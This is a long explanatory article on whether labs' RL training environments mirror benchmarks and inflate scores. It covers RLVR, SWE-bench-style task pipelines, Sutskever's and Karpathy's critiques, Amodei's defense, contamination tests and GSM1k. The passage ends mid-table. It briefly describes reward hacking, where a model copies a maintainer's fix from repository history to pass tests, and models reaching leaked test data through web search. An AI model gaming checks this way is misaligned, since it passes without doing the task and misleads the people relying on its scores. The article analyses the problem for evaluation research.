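# Do training environments modeled on benchmarks produce narrow skills?

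## Benchmarks, training environments and the claim that one is copied from the other

A benchmark (also "evaluation" or "eval") is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks can be exam questions, mathematics problems, bugs in a program or pictures to interpret, and the result is usually a single figure, such as the percentage solved. Benchmarks have strongly influenced the direction of AI research. John Pavlus gives two examples in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In 1987, leading AI systems did no better than crude statistical methods on a speech benchmark from a US defense agency, and this embarrassing result helped cause a long funding shortage. In 2012, a neural network won the image-recognition contest ImageNet by a wide margin, and funding and interest returned.

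Most new benchmarks test large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. AI companies use the scores to advertise new models. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that other companies rely on the same scores when choosing which tools to buy.

A language model first learns by predicting text. Labs then train it further, increasingly on tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. Benchmarks consist largely of the same kind of task. Critics say that labs therefore build training tasks that resemble the benchmarks, and that the resulting models are better at benchmarks than at real work.

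### How the training works

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the training of a family of language models, named this practice reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots took its reward from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces that model with an automatic check that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for any other. By the end of 2025, the researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the new major stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

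*The Environment Model*, documentation from the training infrastructure company Prime Intellect, describes one step of training. The software draws some tasks from a dataset, and the current model attempts them, often over many turns of using tools and reading the results. A grader scores each finished attempt. The training algorithm uses the scores to slightly change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the changed model makes the next round of attempts.

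In outline, training adjusts a model's weights by comparing each attempt's score with the average. Suppose a model attempts one problem eight times and passes twice. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts score 0.75 above average and the failing ones 0.25 below it. The update makes the choices in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable, in proportion to these differences (some algorithms rescale them first). The reward doesn't identify which steps in a passing attempt helped, but over many tasks, steps that tend to lead to a pass become more probable.

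If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every distance is zero and the model learns nothing. People who build tasks therefore have to consider difficulty. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, drew on interviews and messages from 18 people at labs and at companies that sell training tasks. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Tasks become too easy as the model improves, so a lab needs a steady supply of new ones that a program can check.

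A training environment consists of the actions open to the model and everything that determines what those actions do. NVIDIA's *Environments*, a page of documentation for its training library, divides an environment into four parts. The dataset contains the tasks. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to its tools. The state is whatever changes as the model acts, such as files or a database, and it starts clean for each attempt. The verifier, or grader, is the program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. People in the industry use the term loosely, and some call a single task in its own container an "environment". Barber and Denain's examples include a copy of Airbnb's website, where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates, and a copy of Excel, where it must build a pivot table.

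### One repository, two uses

Coding provides the clearest example of a task that can serve as either a benchmark or a training environment. For example, a Python library might have a function that counts the days between two dates but is one day short whenever the span includes 29 February. A user reports the bug on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A maintainer fixes it and adds a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Anyone can then restore the repository to its state before the fix, put it in an isolated container with the user's report, and ask a model to fix the bug. The model opens files, runs commands and edits the code. When it submits its changes, the grader runs the tests. The attempt succeeds if the new test passes and nothing that worked before has broken.

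The same bug report, container and tests can be used unchanged for both benchmarking and training. A benchmark team would run this package on each model it wants to compare and average the result with those of several hundred other packages. A training team would run it eight or sixty-four times on one model and use the results to update its weights.

Both uses are standard. *SERA* (2026) describes SWE-bench, the usual benchmark for coding agents (models that work through a programming task with tools), as a set of such packages from 12 popular Python repositories. The model in *INTELLECT-3* (2025) trained on tasks of the same kind. It had up to 200 turns to fix an issue in a GitHub project, and then the project's test suite ran to check whether the right tests had gone from failing to passing. According to NVIDIA, a verifier's score becomes a benchmark metric during evaluation and the reward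 signal during training. Prime Intellect describes training environments and agent evaluations as "the same abstraction" in its documentation, and advertises about 365,000 agent tasks as "ready for evals and RL training".

A shared format does not prove copying, but in open research the builders of training tasks often say what they used as a model. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) offers 2,438 training tasks "in close alignment with SWE-Bench", drawn from 11 Python repositories that SWE-bench does not use. Its builders kept the repositories separate to avoid contamination, the presence of a benchmark's own questions or answers in the training data. The SWE-Gym tasks are evaluation-shaped tasks, meaning that they copy a benchmark's format, content or grader without being among its items.

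In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) went further by automating the creation of tasks. They began with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) linked to reported issues, from more than 30,000 repositories. Filtering by licence, size and the presence of tests left roughly 153,400. Their software then tried to install each project and run its tests. As in the date example, it kept a task only if at least one test failed before the human fix, the failing tests passed after it, and the tests that had passed before still passed. The team offers the resulting 21,336 tasks, from 3,468 repositories, for reinforcement learning. The same pipeline produced a new benchmark of 294 tasks.

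Some of the 21,000 harvested tasks are bad, with vague bug reports or tests that reject correct fixes, and there are too many to check by hand. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model on human annotations from SWE-bench Verified, the subset of SWE-bench that people had checked, and used it to label every new task for clarity, difficulty and the soundness of its tests. This bears on the charge of copying, because a user who filters by these labels selects training tasks by the benchmark's own standard of a good task. The labels are imperfect, and the least accurate, the one for sound tests, matched the human verdict in 67% of trial cases.

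The result is only partly a copy of SWE-bench. It has the same format and type of grader, but its tasks come from thousands of projects, compared with 12 for SWE-bench. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) widened the range again, to 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages.

### Three distributions and the charge

Let D be the distribution of tasks a model trains on, meaning the kinds of task and how often each comes up. B is the distribution a benchmark samples, and W is the work people want done. For a coding model, D might be 20,000 repository bugs with tests, and B the bugs in SWE-bench. W would cover everything a software team needs, including vague requests, design decisions and code that colleagues must maintain for years.

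Training adjusts the model's weights θ to raise the expected reward over D:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], with the task x drawn from D and the attempt y from the model with weights θ.

A benchmark score estimates the same quantity with x drawn from B. For real work, x comes from W, and r must also be replaced by the value of the finished job to the person who asked for it, which a program can seldom compute. Neither B nor W appears in J(θ). Any improvement on kinds of task outside D, which the model did not train on, is called transfer. How far transfer extends is an open question. *AI in 2025*, a forum review of that year's developments, says it is still unclear, after two years of attempts, whether training on tasks with a verifier transfers to tasks without one.

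The charge is that labs build D close to B, so scores on B rise more than performance on W. In the strongest version of the charge, this happens without anyone cheating. A lab needs a constant supply of checkable tasks. A benchmark already specifies such tasks in detail and has a working grader, and a better score on it sells models. Much of W has no grader. Every team can therefore keep the test items out of its training data, make sensible decisions, and still move D closer to B every year. Karpathy makes a similar point in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, where he calls benchmarks "almost by construction verifiable environments". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the problem as a variant of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

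This claim is about relative gains, so it can be true of a model that has improved a great deal. Suppose a model's score on B rises from 40% to 80%, while the share of real jobs it completes acceptably rises from 30% to 45%. Its users are better off, but anyone who expected a 40-point improvement in their own work was misled.

The charge also rests on two premises, and it fails if either is false. The first is that D is closer to B than to W. This is false when the benchmark is a fair sample of the work, because training near B is then also training near W. The second is that skill declines with distance from D. Practice on repository bugs might teach widely useful habits, such as reproducing a fault before trying to repair it. If most of what a model learns is of that sort, it matters little that the practice tasks resemble the test. Much of the disagreement about benchmark-shaped training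 is about this second premise, which only experiments can settle.

### Other explanations for a high score and weaker work

When a model scores high on a benchmark but disappoints its users, there are at least four possible explanations, and more than one can be true.

- Items leaked: the benchmark's own questions or answers got into the training data, so that part of the score is recall, a case for which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses the term "benchleaking".
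- The model practiced on look-alike tasks and acquired a skill that does not reach far beyond them, which is the charge itself (the same paper's word for optimizing toward a benchmark without its items is "benchmaxxing").
- The grader checks only part of the job: many patches may pass the unit tests, as one researcher remarked to Barber and Denain, while some of them are much better engineering than others.
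- Deployment differs from the test in context and feedback, for instance because a user changes the files while the agent is working, which in *SWE-Touch* (2026) lowered agents' scores by an average of 4.9 points on 25 tasks from one hard coding benchmark and 3.4 points on 25 from another.

Leaks and look-alike practice in training can open a gap between B and W, but so can flaws in the test. A grader that misses things or a test setting tidier than an office would produce a gap even for a model whose developers had never seen a benchmark, so a gap alone does not establish the charge. If the charge is right, the gap should widen as training moves toward B. To check this directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on tasks near B and another on a wider mix, using the same amount of computation, and see whether the first improves more on B without a matching gain on W. Outsiders can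 rarely do this with a leading lab's model, since the trade in training tasks goes on, as Barber and Denain put it, "largely behind closed doors".

The explanations can also reinforce each other. Suppose the date library's container still holds the project's later history, including the maintainer's repair. A model that finds and copies the repair will pass the tests. On a benchmark this earns the model one undeserved point, while in training it makes the model more likely to search for such repairs in future. Earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require is called reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked resistance to it first among the qualities of a good environment. A flaw in a common type of grader therefore does more damage once labs use that type for training as well as testing.

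### Jagged profiles

Critics often point to models' uneven abilities as a symptom of training modeled on benchmarks. A model with a jagged capability profile does well on some tasks and poorly on others that look no harder to people. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) report a clear example in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The model scored 92.5 on mathematics problems that involve pictures, against a human reference of 78.7. It scored 82.7 on counting the things in a picture, against 94.0 for people, and 77.0 on visual recognition, against 98.9. People therefore did better on counting than on mathematics, while the model did the reverse. The human figures come from the separate benchmarks that the study pooled, so the exact margins are less reliable than the reversal.

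Such unevenness fits the charge but does not show what caused it. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) wrote picture tasks that nobody can solve at a glance, such as following one rope through a tangle and reading the labels along it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led most reasoning and coding leaderboards, solved 3.5% of them without tools, while three human participants averaged 96.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to models being unable to go back to an image and look again, and they call for new model architectures as well as new training objectives. If the architecture is at fault, the choice of practice tasks explains less. But they also observe that public leaderboards consist mostly of picture questions that a model can often answer from a single description of the image, and a critic of benchmark-shaped training would expect models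 to be weakest at what the leaderboards leave out.

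## What is known about how labs choose their training tasks

The best-known version of the charge comes from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024 and now runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. He made it in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025), after Patel remarked that models seem smarter than their economic impact implies. Sutskever agreed and described a familiar failure in which a user asks a coding model to fix a bug and the model introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first. Sutskever found it hard to understand how a model that does this could also do so well on difficult evals.

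### Sutskever's argument

He offered two explanations. One, which he called whimsical, is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded, whatever they train on. The other is about who chooses the training tasks.

Pre-training, the text-prediction stage, needs all the available data, so labs don't have to decide what to include. For reinforcement learning, they must choose which tasks to build from an enormous range. Labs have teams that create new environments and add them to the training mix. These teams want the model to look good at release, so they build environments they think will improve its eval scores. This would do little harm if models generalized well, but Sutskever thinks they generalize much worse than people do, so eval scores rise much more than performance on other work.

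He hedged most of this. He introduced the teams with "from what I hear", said that people take inspiration from evals "inadvertently", and claimed only that the habit "could explain a lot". He left OpenAI in the year it released o1, the first prominent model trained with RLVR, so the industry he was describing had mostly developed after his departure. He also has a stake in the conclusion, because his company is betting that the field needs new ideas about generalization more than bigger training runs.

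To illustrate the last step, Sutskever asked Patel to imagine two students. One wants to be the best competitive programmer, so he practices for 10,000 hours, solves every problem and memorizes every technique. The other thinks competitive programming is cool, practices for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said models resemble the first student, but even more so, because labs collect every competitive programming problem ever written and then generate variations.

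Sutskever's story of two students explains well why a high score can mislead. Suppose both score 90 in a contest, but practice accounts for 40 points for the student who practiced 10,000 hours and only 5 for the one who practiced 100. The remaining 50 and 85 points come from ability they already had, which is mostly what an employer should care about. But the story doesn't suggest that practice made the first student narrower. The second student was more able from the start. Sutskever more or less conceded this when Patel asked what that student had been doing before the 100 hours, and he answered that some people have the "it" factor. So the analogy supports the claim that heavy practice makes a high score weaker evidence of general ability. How much of the practice would carry over to a job is still open.

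Patel also wondered whether pre-training might amount to the 10,000 hours of practice, gained without separate training because the relevant material is somewhere in the text. Sutskever replied that pre-training has the advantage of huge amounts of natural data, but that it is very hard to work out how a model relies on that data.

Patel, not Sutskever, suggested that the real reward hackers are the human researchers who focus too much on evals. He saw two possible solutions. Labs could widen the set of environments, so that a model which practices coding contests also practices building good applications of many kinds. Or researchers could ask why winning contests doesn't already bring good judgment about a codebase, and look for a way of training in one environment that improves performance in others. In the terms of the previous section, wider environments move the training distribution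 D toward the work people want done, W, while a better learning method would make skill decline more slowly with distance from D. Sutskever regards weak generalization as the fundamental problem, which favors looking for a better method, though labs can already buy more environments.

### Karpathy's version

Karpathy reached a similar conclusion a month later in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*. He argues that because most benchmarks come with graders, labs can target them with RLVR, or with a weaker method that trains on synthetic examples resembling the test. He therefore expects teams to build environments close to the benchmarks in "embedding space", a numerical map on which similar texts lie near each other. In his account, the model then develops spikes in ability, which he calls "jaggies", that cover the benchmarks. He wrote that training on the test set had become "a new art form" and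 that he had lost trust in benchmarks.

Sutskever said that labs "inadvertently" model training environments on benchmarks, and Karpathy makes the stronger claim that they do so "inevitably". Labs that advertise their benchmark scores have a clear motive and the means to do this, which is good reason to expect some of it at any such lab. But we can't infer how much of it goes on from motive and means alone, and Karpathy names no lab and gives no example of such an environment.

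Karpathy (2026) amended his theory in the spring, in a post summarizing a talk. He asked how the same model can restructure a 100,000-line codebase and also advise someone to walk to the car wash to wash their car. He now thought verifiability was only part of the answer. Revenue and market size also matter, he argued, because they dictate what labs put into the data for reinforcement learning. He said a model handles tasks inside that data easily and struggles with others, but added that he still wasn't fully satisfied with this explanation.

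The amendment matters to the charge because a lab that follows revenue moves D toward the part of W that customers pay for. If a benchmark happens to test paid work, the lab's model will do well on it even if no one aimed at it. The model will be weakest at things like the car wash question, which hardly anyone would pay to have answered. A lab that pursues scores and one that pursues customers could therefore end up with similar models, both excellent at repairing code, and an outsider couldn't tell from the spikes in ability which lab was which.

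### Evidence from the trade in training tasks

Barber and Denain's interviews, published in early 2026, are a source closer to the people who choose the training tasks. They interviewed 18 people, nine on calls and nine by text or email. Some came from "neolabs", newer model developers such as the coding company Cursor.

According to Barber and Denain, labs buy environments mainly for training. An employee of one startup estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Even if that guess is right, we can't infer from it whether the training tasks look like benchmarks. Sellers often can't say how labs use the environments they buy. A lab may use an environment for reinforcement learning, or it may collect successful attempts and train a model to imitate them, and one founder said it would be hard to know how much of each his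 customers were doing.

Some training tasks are modeled on benchmarks. Prime Intellect pays bounties to developers who build environments, and its list includes environments based on prominent benchmarks, alongside AI research tasks and textbook questions. The bounties are good evidence that some builders of environments want benchmark-derived tasks, but Prime Intellect is not one of the leading labs, and its list doesn't show what those labs buy. A neolab researcher also said that the people best at making training tasks are probably those "who create benchmarks that actually get used". If labs hire these people to make training tasks, the tasks will resemble benchmarks because the same people design both.

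Other answers fit the charge less well. One founder had watched coding environments go beyond SWE-bench-style tasks toward a setting with the tools a software engineer uses: GitHub, an issue tracker and a code editor. Demand was growing for office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Mathematics may have been going the other way. One interviewee thought it might be shrinking, and a founder observed that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities. That is a strange complaint from a trade that cares only about scores, since mathematics has famous benchmarks and answers that cost almost nothing to check. (Models may also have been running out of room to improve on the well-known tests.)

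Kourabi and Patel (2026) give more detail on particular buyers in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster. They write that OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, often at about $20,000 each, to train ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users. They think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies. They say researchers on different teams have driven the purchases at Google DeepMind. They also believe that buyers are acquiring defunct startups just to make tasks from their private code repositories. If they are right, these buyers want something the benchmarks don't contain, since private code is of no special use for imitating the content of a public benchmark.

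Labs may still want their training tasks in the benchmark's format. Kourabi and Patel use public research to infer how labs build coding tasks. They describe the SWE-rebench pipeline, covered in the previous section, which collects bugs, and SWE-smith, which adds bugs to working repositories. In SWE-smith, a language model may write subtle errors into a function or undo an old improvement, or a simple program may delete a loop or swap the branches of a condition. The software keeps a bug only if it breaks at least one existing test. Kourabi and Patel think a combination of the two approaches is probably close to what leading labs do. If so, a lab can train a model on thousands of tasks from code that no benchmark has used, but in every task the model will still have to make failing tests pass.

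### What the labs have disclosed

Some developers have said that they train on tasks like those in benchmarks. INTELLECT-3's training on GitHub issues is one example. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel. NVIDIA built training prompts for Nemotron-4 from the taxonomy of instructions in the IFEval benchmark. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that other companies' releases describe training on mathematics contests such as the AIME, an American school competition whose problems also serve as a benchmark.

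These disclosures show what the tasks looked like but rarely explain why a team chose them. GitHub issues are an obvious choice for any team that wants to train a model to repair software.

The Chinese lab MiniMax has been unusually frank about the gap between benchmark scores and real-world usefulness. A member of its training staff wrote in MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025) that an agent can top a tool-use leaderboard and then fail badly at a simple real-world task. MiniMax's *M2.1* (2026), published in January, has a section on the gap between SWE-bench and real coding, which begins by calling SWE-bench the most authoritative standard for code generation in 2025. With a later model, M2.5, MiniMax introduced its own search test because, it said, using a search engine is only a small part of professional research, and most of the work is digging through dense web pages.

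A lab has little reason to invent a weakness in the tests it advertises with, so these statements are some evidence that the gap exists. But they are also product announcements, which present the newest model as progress on the problem. Public benchmarks also still have considerable influence at MiniMax. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report on these models, leads with figures such as 56.2 on SWE-bench Pro and 57.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and it cites rising scores on agentic benchmarks as evidence that the company's self-improvement method works. Benchmarks can shape a model this way even if nobody copies a task, since a team can try several training methods or task mixes and keep whichever raises the scores.

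It is well documented, through job advertisements, prices and the sellers' own accounts, that labs have teams and suppliers producing environments. Open projects and labs that publish their methods provide most of the evidence that some training tasks share a benchmark's format. The claim that staff at the leading labs pick tasks to raise particular scores has less support. It rests on what Sutskever had heard and on what Karpathy considers inevitable. No one quoted by Barber and Denain describes a lab ordering tasks for that purpose, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because contracts are private and one reason labs gave work to their own staff was to keep their training priorities confidential. No one outside the labs has figures for the share of a leading lab's training tasks that imitate a benchmark. *AI in 2025* reports a similar uncertainty about results, calling the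 year's apparent progress an "unknown mixture" of real improvement, hidden contamination and benchmaxxing.

### The defense

Amodei has given the fullest reply from a leading lab, also to Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei*, February 2026). Patel asked why companies build environments to teach models Slack and other software if models are learning to pick things up as they go. Amodei said he couldn't speak for others, but that Anthropic wants a lot of varied data because variety produces generalization. He said an environment isn't meant to cover a specific skill, just as a document in pre-training isn't meant to teach the model that document.

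Amodei bases this on OpenAI's early language models. GPT-1, from 2018, was trained on a narrow body of literary text, and getting better at that text did little to improve it on other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad collection of web pages and began to generalize. Amodei recalled that when given a list of house sizes and prices, the model would continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as training expands from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. Dwarkesh Patel's remedy is also more varied environments, and Amodei's argument gives a reason to think that enough variety will eventually produce broader skills.

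It is less certain whether the history will repeat itself, partly because training tasks are expensive. OpenAI could collect web pages for GPT-2 almost for free. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000, and up to $20,000 for rare, complex ones in software. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If all of that went on tasks at the usual prices, it would buy between 500,000 and 5 million, far fewer than the number of pages in a web scrape. Automatic pipelines make tasks much more cheaply, but they work best where a grader already exists, as in a code repository with tests. A lab that wants variety on a budget therefore has a reason to return to the kinds of task that benchmarks use.

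Another defense accepts that training tasks resemble benchmarks but denies that this is a fault. SWE-bench consists of problems from real software projects. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, has more than 1,000 tasks, such as preparing a tax return, from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped create them, and expert judges compare the model's work with a human expert's. Labs also pay doctors, lawyers and finance professionals to write training tasks, and Kourabi and Patel note that these are the sort of people who would help build a test like GDPval. Training tasks and test tasks may therefore look alike because both are based on the same jobs. If so, the first premise of the charge, that labs' training tasks are closer to the benchmarks than to real work, is false.

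The growing trade in office tasks makes this defense stronger than it was when labs trained models mostly on mathematics and contest programming. But the defense is limited because labs look for tasks that are "quantifiable" as well as valuable, according to one founder who predicted that office tasks would "explode". A program can check the totals in a pivot table more easily than it can judge whether a set of slides will persuade a client, and a lab that needs scores for thousands of attempts can't ask an expert about each one. One lab researcher also complained to Barber and Denain that many of the website clones used for training are too buggy to be useful.

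So even a lab that thinks only about its customers will train mostly on the parts of their work that can be scored. Amodei was almost certain about tasks that can be checked, but had a little doubt about tasks that can't, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. When Dwarkesh Patel suggested that this showed a lack of faith in generalization, Amodei answered that training on checkable tasks was already producing substantial gains on tasks that can't be checked. If he is right about the size of those gains, the labs' choice of tasks matters much less.

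## Leaked test questions compared with practice on look-alike questions

Amodei's defense depends on gains carrying over to tasks a model hasn't practiced. A higher benchmark score can't establish that they do, because both contamination and practice on look-alike questions can raise it. Contamination means that the training tasks D include items from the benchmark. In look-alike practice, D includes none of those items, but its distribution is close to the benchmark's distribution B.

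GSM8K is a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In one problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. A model that saw this problem in training can answer 624 from memory. A model that practiced on thousands of similar problems has to work it out, which is a real skill. But it may also have learned to assume that the answer is always a positive whole number and that every figure matters, habits that would be less useful with household bills.

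The word "contamination" often covers both leaked test questions and look-alikes. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) uses it for training data "closely resembling benchmark questions". Limiting the word to leaked questions is more useful here because it separates the two.

### How to detect each one

The most direct check for a leak is whether the model can reproduce the test. Researchers can give it the first half of a question and see if it supplies the rest, or they can compute how probable the model finds the exact wording:

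(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here the xᵢ are the successive pieces of the question, and dividing by c, the number of characters, makes long and short questions comparable. A model trained many times on a text gives each next piece a high probability, so its figure is closer to zero. In a 2026 audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI concluded that leading models had been trained on some of its problems. Such evidence suggests that the text was in the training data, but it doesn't show how many points the leak added to the score.

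A leak can also happen during the test, if the model can search the web. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes an experiment in which researchers blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosted some of the test data. Some models' scores on question-answering benchmarks fell by 15%.

A second check is to write new questions to the old specification and compare the scores. A third is to change the type of test, for instance by asking for the same knowledge in another format or adding rules that nobody has trained for, as IFBench does for instruction following. The table shows the results each check would give for three imaginary models. All three scored 50 on every test before training and now score 80 on the benchmark.

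| What raised the score | Original test | New questions, old format | New type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of leaked questions | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Practice on look-alikes | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| A broader skill | 80 | 80 | 80 |

New questions in the old format identify the model that memorized the test. Only a new type of test can separate the other two, because whatever a model has learned about the format works just as well on new questions in that format. Real models will be mixtures of the three.

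The new type of test may be harder, so a drop from 80 on the first test to 60 on the second means little unless researchers also know how an unprepared model does on both, or how the same model did before training. The second test may also cover different skills, in which case it will miss some real improvements.

### Score inflation in schools

Education researchers have worked on this problem for decades. Daniel Koretz, who taught educational measurement at Harvard, explained it in an interview with the blogger Eduwonkette (2008), *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us*. A school test samples a small part of a large domain, much as an opinion poll questions a few people to learn about a whole country. This works well when little depends on the result. But when schools have to raise their scores, teachers have a reason to focus on the material the test samples and neglect the rest.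 Scores then rise more than students' knowledge of the domain, which Koretz calls score inflation.

Teachers can only drill students on look-alike questions if they can predict something about the next test, such as its content, format, style or scoring. They usually can, partly because new exam papers are expensive and difficult to write, Koretz told the education magazine Tes. He counts a gain as real if students can also do well when they meet "unfamiliar particulars", a phrase he takes from Audrey Qualls, such as problems at work that don't look like the state exam.

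Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, applied this criterion to third-graders in a large, poor urban school district. The district used one commercial test until 1986, then switched to another. In the median school, the mathematics score fell by about half a school year at the switch. By 1990 it had recovered and was well above the national average. The researchers then gave samples of pupils an additional test and compared each pupil's results on the two tests.

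Some pupils took a parallel form of the current test, with new questions in the same format. Their median in mathematics was the 78th percentile on both. Others took the test that the district had abandoned four years earlier, also a conventional multiple-choice test. Their median was the 67th percentile on the current test and the 51st on the old one. A third group took a test that the researchers had written to cover the current test's content in a different format, with open-ended questions and some that had more than one correct answer. This group scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics, even after the researchers had used pupils in two other districts to adjust for the harder format.

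Checking the district with only the parallel form would have revealed nothing wrong. The teachers apparently hadn't drilled the exact questions, yet much of their pupils' success was specific to one test. The parallel form can't completely rule out leaked questions, because pupils had less reason to try on the researchers' test but more practice by then, and these two effects could have hidden a small leak. The inflation also wasn't uniform. In reading, scores dropped 7 points on the new-format test and only about 4 on the old test.

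In *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, Phelps (2017) rejects the belief that high stakes lead to teaching to the test and so to inflated scores. He returns to the scandal that began the debate in the 1980s, when the physician John J. Cannell discovered that every US state with national tests claimed to be above average. Cannell blamed cheating by educators. Cheating here corresponds to leaked questions, and teaching to the test to practice on look-alike questions. In the 1991 district, results on the parallel form favor practice as the explanation, because stolen questions would not have helped pupils on a form that didn't contain them.

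Koretz's work also gives reason to doubt that benchmarks made from real jobs are harmless to train for. In school testing, the equivalent idea is "alignment", the hope that if a test closely matches the curriculum, teaching to it is just good teaching. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argued that alignment can't prevent inflation, because even a well-aligned test leaves out most of the domain. Some of the worst known inflation occurred in Kentucky, whose tests the state had built around its own standards. Likewise, a benchmark of several hundred real tasks can be a fair sample of a profession until developers train for the particulars of that sample. The claim that such training is harmless therefore holds only if labs train on the whole job, including the parts the benchmark omits.

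### GSM1k: new questions in the old format

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a parallel form of GSM8K that they kept private. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems, then wrote new ones that took the same number of steps to solve. A second group solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped any problem where the two answers differed. They kept 1,205 of 2,108 candidates, chosen so that the answers were also about as large as those in GSM8K.

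Three checks compared the new problems with the GSM8K problems they were meant to match. People paid to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Under time pressure, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old. Two early language models, which could not have trained on GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

Many newer models did worse on the new GSM1k problems, by up to 8%. Almost every size and release of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models showed this drop. But even these models could solve arithmetic problems they had never seen. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of GSM1k. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop.

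The leading models may have achieved this result because their developers were more careful to remove test questions, or because the models were good enough at arithmetic that a leak made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean only its largest model's data.

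Neither explanation involves look-alike practice. The team built GSM1k so that people couldn't tell it from GSM8K, so any trick for GSM8K problems should work on GSM1k too. A lab could have trained a model on a million imitation GSM8K problems, and the model would have passed this check.

The study's evidence on memorization is also mixed. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had an especially large drop, yet it assigned the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models, whose published training data contains a few GSM8K problems, assigned it a very high probability, and their scores hardly dropped. So a small leak doesn't necessarily inflate a score, and scores can be inflated for reasons other than an obvious leak. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers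 collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chose which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score.

Choosing a model version by its GSM8K score would produce this kind of drop from GSM8K to GSM1k. Suppose a team trains twenty equally good versions and keeps the one that scores highest on GSM8K. That version was partly lucky with those particular questions, and its luck won't carry over to a new set. Training on look-alike questions is a less natural explanation, since it should help about equally on both sets. It could explain a drop if the training questions resembled GSM8K more closely than GSM1k does, for instance because the developers had reworded GSM8K problems.

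Top models were already scoring above 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, so neither GSM8K nor GSM1k can now distinguish between leading models. GSM1k also does not settle the charge that labs train on imitations of benchmarks.

### The Oracle Performance Gap

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, which first appeared in October 2025, took the opposite approach and leaked the test on purpose. Many benchmarks come in two parts, a training split for practice and a test split for the score. The team trained one copy of a model on the training split, as usual. They trained another copy, the "oracle", on the test split itself. Then they tested both copies on the test split and computed what they call the Oracle Performance Gap:

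Gap = (oracle's accuracy − ordinary copy's accuracy) / oracle's accuracy

If the oracle, which has seen the actual test questions, scored 80% and the ordinary copy, which has practiced only on similar ones, scored 60%, the gap would be 25%, because the 20-point difference is a quarter of the oracle's score. In effect, the gap measures how much seeing the actual questions improves the score compared with practicing on similar ones.

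The models were two small ones from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, trained by reinforcement learning with an automatic check. The four benchmarks were MATH, GSM8K, DeepScaler (another collection of mathematics problems) and HeadQA (healthcare questions). The accuracies below are for the larger model.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training split | Trained on test split | Gap |
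|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80% | 74.04% | 74.00% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.40% | 91.72% | 91.87% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.70% | 42.36% | 42.64% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.24% | 75.20% | 75.60% | 0.53% |

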